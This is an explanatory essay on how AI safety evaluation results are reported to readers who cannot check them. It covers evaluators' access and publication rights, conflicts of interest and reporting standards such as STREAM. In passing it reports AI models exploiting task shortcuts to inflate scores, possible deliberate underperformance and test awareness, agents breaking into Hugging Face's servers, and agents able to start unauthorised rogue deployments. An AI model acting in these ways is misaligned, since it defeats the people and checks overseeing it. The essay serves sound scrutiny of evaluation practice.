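# How AI safety evaluation results are reported to people who cannot check them

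## What the recipient of an evaluation result takes on trust

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The companies that build the most capable models run such tests themselves and invite outside organisations to run others. The results bear on whether a company releases a model and what safeguards it adds. Most of the people who have to act on the results only read about the tests. They have no access to the models, the test questions or the company's internal data, so they must decide how much of what they read to believe. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for statements that people rely on in this way.

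### From the test run to the reader

The developer is the company that builds the model and usually controls access to it. The evaluator is whoever runs or reviews the tests. This can be a team inside the developer or an external body such as METR, a nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, or SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. The recipient is anyone who must act on the result but cannot check it, such as a regulator, a board member or a business customer.

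A result usually reaches the recipient in stages. The evaluator runs the test, keeps the raw record of prompts, outputs and scores, and writes a report. For example, the security firm Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one suite of hacking tests (GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%) and none of the "Elite" ones. The developer often sees such a report before the public does. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and includes summaries of their findings in its own documentation. Somebody then condenses that documentation into a blog post or a briefing, a regulator or journalist works from the condensed version, and the reader gets a paragraph or a sentence. Even before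 this condensing, developers' own accounts of how they reached their results are often scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The developer's own account is normally a system card, also called a model card or model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) defines it as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with each new model, to explain how test results, possible routes to harm and safeguards add up to an overall level of risk. An external review is an outside body's published judgement of a risk report, which the reviewer reads with few or no redactions. An audit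 is broader. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who then assures others that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

### The premises behind one sentence

Suppose a summary contains the sentence "The model scored below the expert baseline, so it does not reach the danger threshold." The expert baseline is the score that human specialists get on the same test, and the danger threshold is the level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic made a similar claim when it stated that Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for biological weapons. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique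 of the reports released with 2025 models, quotes this statement and says that Anthropic mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

A premise, in what follows, is a statement that must be true for the reported result to support the conclusion drawn from it. The invented sentence has at least six:

1. The model that the evaluator tested is the model that the developer released.
2. The evaluator tried hard enough to bring out the ability in question.
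3. The software around the model and the budget for the test were adequate.
4. The scoring was right.
5. The model did not underperform on purpose.
6. The test stands for the real danger.

The recipient has to trust that the model tested is the model released. Developers produce many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and an outside tester has no independent way of knowing which one will be released. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate", so the match between the tested and released models rests on someone's statement. Even a true match may not last. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep adjusting models and the software around them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

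Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's capabilities during a test, and poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. AI Lab Watch gives some large examples. When other researchers redid Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. AI Lab Watch admits that it hand-picked these cases, and they concern old models. But Anthropic itself admitted in October 2024, in a statement still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Short testing periods add to the worry. SecureBio, for example, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra,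 according to NPR.

Elicitation is closely tied to the harness, the software that surrounds a model in a test and supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. A harness that saves progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one. Results also depend on the budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the top budget. OpenAI recommends presenting the score in such cases as a lower bound. If a lower bound is reported as "below the baseline", the model's true ability could still be above the baseline.

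Scoring errors can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes at a stated success rate, at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and OpenAI reports that removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Refusals can cause the opposite error. SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. An evaluator who counts each refusal as a wrong answer will report low ability in a model that may know the answers.

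The premise that the model did not underperform on purpose is the hardest to test, because the evidence comes from the model's own conduct. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, put GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. This is somewhat reassuring, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. Honest behaviour from a model that suspects a test is rather weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. Specialists disagree about how serious this is. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who thinks the field is losing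 the ability to evaluate models that believe they are unobserved, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who sees fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks for any long-term goal.

Finally, the recipient has to trust that the test measures the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, asks whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology, and whether hacking exercises measure attack skills or puzzle-solving. The invented sentence compares the model with experts, but Anthropic's threshold for ordinary biological weapons concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model can score below experts and still give those people significant help. Conversely, AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the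 expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and that OpenAI placed it under the threshold without explaining why.

### Adding up small doubts

Suppose a recipient is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and suppose the premises are independent, so that the failure of one makes no other failure more or less likely. The probability that all six are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95^6 ≈ 0.74.

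A reader who is 95% confident in each of the six premises should still allow about one chance in four that at least one is false. With 90% confidence in each, the chance that all six are true drops to 53%. To be 95% sure of all six, the reader would have to be a little over 99% sure of each. A single weak premise can lower the chance about as much. If the reader is 95% confident in five premises but only 70% confident in the one about elicitation, the chance that all six are true is 54%.

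Real premises are not independent. An evaluator with only four days, for example, may skimp on both elicitation and scoring. Failures that share a cause tend to occur together, which raises the probability that all six premises hold. That probability would be 70% (1 − 6 × 0.05) if no two failures ever coincided and 95% if they always did. The 74% figure assumes independence, so it is somewhat pessimistic. The 95% assumed for each premise is only an illustration, and a recipient will seldom have good grounds for any exact number.

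A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails, so the result does not mean that there is a 26% chance that the model is dangerous. According to AI Lab Watch, Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, even though the tests Meta relied on could not have shown this. METR (2026) externally reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. It based its agreement on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If the six premises together guaranteed the conclusion, a reader should be at least 74% confident in it, and would need evidence from outside the argument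 to be more confident than that.

### Why the recipient cannot simply check

The most obvious obstacle to checking a result is that the recipient often cannot get the model that was tested. Outside evaluators often test before release, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. Even after release, the tested version may be unavailable to ordinary customers, because evaluators of dangerous abilities often use a version without safeguards, which answers harmful requests. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer may keep some dangerous systems for internal use.

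Recipients may also have to take the test materials on trust. A good set of questions about weaponising a pathogen is dangerous to publish, and publication would also ruin it as a test, since later models might be trained on the answers and score well from memory. OpenAI calls this contamination and recommends private or newly written tasks. Secrecy stops outsiders from checking a score but also helps keep it accurate, so recipients cannot treat a refusal to publish the questions as a sign of bad faith.

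Anthropic's policy allows it to redact trade secrets, such as technical details of its models and training methods, as well as material it withholds for legal, safety or privacy reasons. Even a recipient with full access would often lack the means to use it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in the question, says that repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a good deal of computing power. Even then, the outputs vary from run to run. When OpenAI studied how dangerous its openly released gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm, it asked outside experts to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments, saying that few organisations beyond the major developers have the necessary infrastructure and skill. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification,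 told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust in these companies, because many details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. AI Lab Watch puts more of the blame on the developers. In its view, they could easily explain how they interpret their results and what result would change their minds, without revealing secrets. Both points seem right. A published explanation would let a recipient check the step from score to conclusion, but the recipient would still have to take the score itself on trust. Some other missing facts would also be harmless to publish. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access, and several proposed reporting standards aim to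 correct this.

### Losing a premise and distorting one

A report of an evaluation result may omit a premise or distort it. A full account of the British hacking test, for example, would give the success rate, the budget of 100 million tokens and the fact that performance was still rising. A summary that gives the success rate without the budget omits a premise. Calling that rate the limit of the model's ability distorts one, because it replaces the qualification with a false statement.

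AI Lab Watch describes a real case in which a warning was dropped from later reporting. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it considered one biology benchmark saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for the test to be informative, and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic stated only that they were below the threshold. It did not repeat the earlier warning or mention having given it.

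In its review, METR found a distortion in Anthropic's summary of an internal survey on the use of the model, which was part of Anthropic's evidence about automated research. The summary counted one missing answer as a negative answer. One answer matters little in a large survey, but METR had already criticised this survey for its sample size. The Frontier Model Forum lists the general form of this error, treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, among common flaws in safety arguments.

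Recipients can notice a missing premise more easily than a distorted one. Someone who knows that a score depends on a budget can see that a summary doesn't give one, and can ask for it. But a count with a wrong entry looks as complete as a correct one, so only someone who can compare the summary with the answers behind it can find the error.

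## Agreeing on access, publication rights and independence before testing

An external evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and developers attach conditions to that permission. The two sides usually agree on the conditions in a contract before testing begins. The contract sets which questions the evaluator may investigate, what evidence it sees and which findings it may publish, so it largely determines what a recipient eventually reads. In October 2026, Reuters reported that no agreed standards or legislation governed such reviews, and that some experts feared developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

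### Scope and depth of access

The scope is the set of questions the evaluator may investigate. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Staff from these four outside organisations would work inside OpenAI as embedded evaluators.

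METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in a single training run. According to terms quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, this is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Even from a thorough report on this run, a reader could learn little about models from other runs.

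Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, its word for a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task), according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Even if Transluce concludes that the tests are good, readers will still need the models' results on them. Zvi objects that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

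Two evaluators with the same scope can still see very different evidence. OpenAI offers its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects to both limits in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), arguing that employees show outside researchers what they are missing.

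Anthropic's agreement with METR allows deeper access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows why such details matter. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over long periods) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete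 records, and readers might not have known.

Even six days was too little time to read everything, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reported this in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), but the admission comes from the researchers' own report.

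An agreement can also settle which version of a model the evaluator gets. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Testers who have both can notice changes made late in development.

### Who controls the published text

Developers have often kept the right to approve what an evaluator publishes. METR evaluated OpenAI models under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the text. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says that earlier arrangements with companies required it to submit certain reports for review and approval. A developer with this right can delay a report, negotiate its wording or block it, and readers may be unable to tell.

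METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026 under a different arrangement, in which the companies it covered (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy one week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits in response to their comments. Each company could still remove non-public information about itself.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. Third-tier evaluators also get access like an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to the second tier's. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological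 weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it means that a new evaluator writes its first report while Anthropic is deciding whether to expand its access and freedom.

A developer that gives up the right to approve publication normally keeps a right to redact, and its remaining control depends on the permitted grounds for redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Zvi, Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public.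 That could be a serious gap, since a developer may use its most capable models internally well before release.

Readers also need to know whether the evaluator may disclose that it removed material, because a redacted report can otherwise look complete. Anthropic lets METR publicly question redactions without revealing the withheld material. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

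Timing matters because models change quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, describes AI agents that the four companies used between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. It expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months, so the report was already somewhat out of date when it appeared. Reviews of single documents can take as long. METR's *Updates* page lists its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, and reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Some delay is justified, for example when an evaluator finds a security weakness that the developer should fix before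 others learn of it. OpenAI's November terms provide for "responsible disclosure periods".

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may examine | Who decides on publication | What the developer may remove | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier evaluations of OpenAI models | The model, often before release | OpenAI approves the text | Confidential material | OpenAI, METR |
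| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Four companies' most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information on their use and monitoring | METR, after a one-week courtesy notice | Any non-public information about the company | METR |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic approves the text | Covered by the approval right | Reuters |
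| Anthropic, second tier | More information | The evaluator | Redactions that the evaluator may challenge publicly | Reuters |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk staff see them | METR | Narrowly defined redactions that METR may challenge publicly | Reuters |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Zvi |
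| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | METR, after redaction | Confidential information | Zvi, Boise State Public Radio |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests, their results and selected models, for six weeks | Transluce, but not on internal-only models | Confidential information | Zvi, Boise State Public Radio |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Goodfire, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential information | Zvi, Boise State Public Radio |

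### Payment and other interests

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it. METR avoids this by accepting no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments. It raises money elsewhere, and secured commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to models and free tokens to run them, and a developer displeased with a report could decline to share its next model.

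METR's list of model evaluations suggests how much this access matters. Twelve of the fifteen entries are partnerships with a developer. The other three, done with no company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without permission. METR can also test other companies' models independently once they are on sale, but by then it is too late to inform the decision to release them.

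Few evaluators can count on donations of this size. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who will pay for this work, and argues that evaluators need a viable business model. If developers pay, evaluators become their suppliers. Even when they don't pay, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid displeasing them.

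Evaluators may have commercial interests beyond the evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty belongs to Accenture, a consulting company that sells technology services. If Accenture earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's Claude models, a damaging report from Faculty could hurt its parent's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. Recipients of Faculty's findings would need to know how much business Accenture does with Anthropic or through its products, and whether the people doing that business have any say over the evaluation.

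Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI raises a similar question. Zvi cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. But Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and Zvi thinks it looks much like contract work. Such work could be valuable and still give outsiders little reason to trust it. OpenAI's November terms include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which normally limit how soon people can move between an evaluator and the company it assessed.

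### The right to leave silently

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, each company first gave METR access to models and internal information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Until a company gave that approval, it could leave the exercise for any reason without METR announcing it. A company could therefore apparently read the private report about itself before deciding whether to stay.

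A company has more reason to leave an evaluation if the findings look bad. If companies with bad findings leave more often than others, the published results will be more favourable than the full set the evaluator found, even if every statement in the reports is true. Readers cannot correct for the missing results because, when a company leaves silently, they cannot tell how many companies took part at the start. They know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed in METR's exercise, but not whether a fifth company joined and left.

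METR's staff may not be free to fill the gap informally either. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and covers non-public access and relationships with developers.

The option to leave can also affect reports on companies that stay. An evaluator that has spent weeks on an exercise may soften its wording to keep a participant from leaving near the end. Still, participation was voluntary, and without the option METR might have recruited fewer companies and the public would have learned less. METR could reduce the bias with little downside by publishing the number of participants at the start. Readers would then notice a departure, even if they never learned which company left or why.

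### How good relations affected METR's judgement

METR is unusually open about the pressure it works under. The *Frontier Risk Report* says that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. The silent exit was one result. METR also set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so the report would give little help to a customer choosing between two of the four developers. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

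A careful author should leave out weak and irrelevant claims, so that last rule seems reasonable if METR applied it equally to claims that flattered the companies. METR's account does not make clear whether it did. An evaluator that drops weak criticism but keeps weak praise will produce a report that is too favorable, even though it can defend each omission.

METR and Redwood made a similar admission about the Hugging Face investigation. They edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. According to Reuters, they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. In both cases the evaluators stood by their conclusions.

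These admissions make METR more believable, because an organisation that wanted to hide the pressure would be unlikely to describe it in detail. They also give readers reason to expect that the full account is, if anything, a little worse than the published one. It is hard to say how much worse, because only METR and the companies know what METR left out. The political scientist Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, thinks the problem is general. She told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and know "that it comes at a cost".

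### The dispute over editorial control

Many of the terms in the table came out of a dispute in the autumn of 2026. In September, while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". Within days of Amodei's call, OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

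Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access inside the companies and protection from retaliation. Publication rights alone don't prevent retaliation, because a developer can let an evaluator publish a harsh report and then never invite it back.

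In private negotiations, the companies offered less than they had promised publicly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

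The fear has some basis. An evaluator that works inside several competing companies sees secrets that their rivals would want, and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, METR's publicly accessible systems were probed. METR believes that no sensitive information was reached. But the proposed remedies would weaken the evaluations. Employees may speak less freely with a colleague watching. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so a ban on working at two developers at once would leave each developer with fewer qualified evaluators to choose from. It would also make exercises like METR's four-company report difficult.

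Redaction cannot fully separate trade secrets from safety information, because they are sometimes the same information. For example, how a developer rewards a model during training may be commercially valuable and may also be the best evidence of whether training encouraged deception. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it already knew that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether major redactions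 had occurred. These replies are broadly consistent with what the sources said. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. Under the tiers that Anthropic announced later that month, METR can publish without approval but SecureBio needs it, which fits both accounts.

OpenAI's November agreements drew more criticism, largely because of Altman's promise. Von Arx asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most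 sensitive tools and models. The access does seem valuable, and Zvi, one of the critics, welcomes all four projects. But the assessors clearly have less access than an employee, so readers of the resulting reports should not assume they could look wherever they wanted.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The firings are relevant to evaluation because Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident.

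Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any company secrets. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

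OpenAI rejects this version. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said they had broken its policies more than once, the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, perhaps for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

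The dismissals could make evaluations worse whichever side is right. An evaluator depends on employees to explain records and mention problems it would not think to look for. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, but it is plausible that they are afraid.

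The three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to pull back from METR. So far it has not cut METR off. METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system on 22 October, and OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR in November. But if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. An employee with bad news about a manager might still prefer to say nothing. In their letter, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the dismissed researchers had asked OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

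## Recording what was tested and how

An evaluator with wide access and full publication rights can still write a report that outsiders cannot judge. Outsiders can learn little from a score if they don't know which model the evaluator tested, how hard the questions were or what a person would have scored. Several groups have therefore listed facts that a report should contain.

### From model cards to reporting standards

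Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a common format for describing a model and its test results. Most leading developers now publish similar documents, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found little consistency in the details developers give about dangerous-capability tests. Other fields have had the same problem. Medical researchers follow the CONSORT guidelines when they report clinical trials, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a checklist in 2019 that has authors describe their models, data and code.

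Government institutes have begun to agree on some basics. An international network of them says evaluators should describe each test separately, including its elicitation, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, according to a consensus published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should state what a test is for and which uses of the model it should inform. The US institute has released draft best practices for automated benchmarks for public comment (NIST, 2026).

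### The STREAM criteria

STREAM is much more specific. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method). It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. On each criterion, reviewers give a report nothing, half a point for a stated minimum of information, or one point for more. The information must be in the developer's own report, so that readers don't have to search other papers for it. The points measure only the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks by fully describing a bad test, and readers can then see that the test is bad.

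The developer must describe the threat behind each test, including the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the ability that would help the attacker. Readers can then notice if, for example, a test of expert skills is used to support an argument about novices. The developer must also state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. If it chose them afterwards, it may have fitted them to the result. It must include a sample question and answer and state whether they are typical. A test of "knowledge of biological weapons" could require recalling a textbook fact or planning an experiment, and one example usually shows which.

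The number of questions shows how much luck could affect the score. If the developer used only part of a test, how it chose the questions shows whether it might have picked the easy ones. The developer must give the answer format and scoring method, and flag any departure from the test designer's recommendations. The format matters because multiple-choice questions are often easier than open ones. The developer must also say who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it, because errors in the key can lower the score of a model that answers correctly.

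If people grade the answers, the developer must say how many graders there were, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited, so that readers can judge whether they knew the subject. It must describe the grading instructions and state whether graders knew which answers came from the model, since knowing could bias them. It must also report how often graders agreed, because frequent disagreement suggests vague questions or instructions. If an AI model grades the answers, the developer must name it and describe any modifications. Researchers have found that AI graders favour models from their own family. The developer must also describe the rubric and grading process, so that readers can spot loose rules, and state whether anyone checked the automatic grades against grades from humans or another independent source.

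The criteria on elicitation first require the developer to state the exact version of the model tested. If it released a different version, it must estimate how the two versions' abilities differ. It must list the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get around them. It must also disclose how far refusals affected the test, because a reader may otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Finally, it must describe the prompts, tools, extra training and computing limits, which a reader can compare with what a determined attacker could manage.

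McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and best scores to be the most informative results. The best score matters because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. The developer must also report a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, so that readers can tell whether a difference between two scores might be due to chance. It must report results under other conditions, such as with more tools or fewer safeguards, or state that it tried none. This makes it harder to publish only the results from the most flattering set-up.

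A developer that compares its model with people must state how many took part, what they specialised in and how it recruited them, so that readers can tell whether they were experts in the relevant field. It must give their scores, with uncertainty, and disclose any difference between their test and the model's. It must also report their time, resources and incentives, because rushed or bored experts score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human comparison must explain why, so that readers can tell a considered decision from an oversight, and must offer another reference point. Readers should be wary if the only reference point is an earlier model, because each new model may look slightly better than the last while the series overtakes human experts.

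The remaining criteria cover how the developer got from scores to a decision. The developer must state its conclusion about risk and how much each test contributed to it, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a weak test. It must state what evidence would have changed its mind, because if nothing would have, the tests made no difference to the decision. It must predict how performance could improve over the next three to six months, so that readers know how long a reassuring result may last. It must report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, since a few hours suggests a rushed decision. Finally, it must disclose notable disagreements among those staff, so that readers know whether the decision was close.

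### Rewriting a bare sentence

Suppose a system card contains only the sentence "The model scored 47% on our virology test, well below the experts' 62%." The table expands that sentence into a STREAM entry. The model and test are imaginary, and most of the numbers come from examples that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for separate criteria.

| What the developer records | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A small group with undergraduate science training tries to make a known virus and needs expert help when experiments fail |
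| Deciding score, chosen before testing | Below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability; 60% or more calls for further tests |
| Sample question | One typical question about a failed experiment, with the virus's name removed, and a good answer |
| Test | All 48 questions, with written answers; two microbiologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it |
| Grading | Three microbiologists per answer, who did not know which answers came from the model; high agreement |
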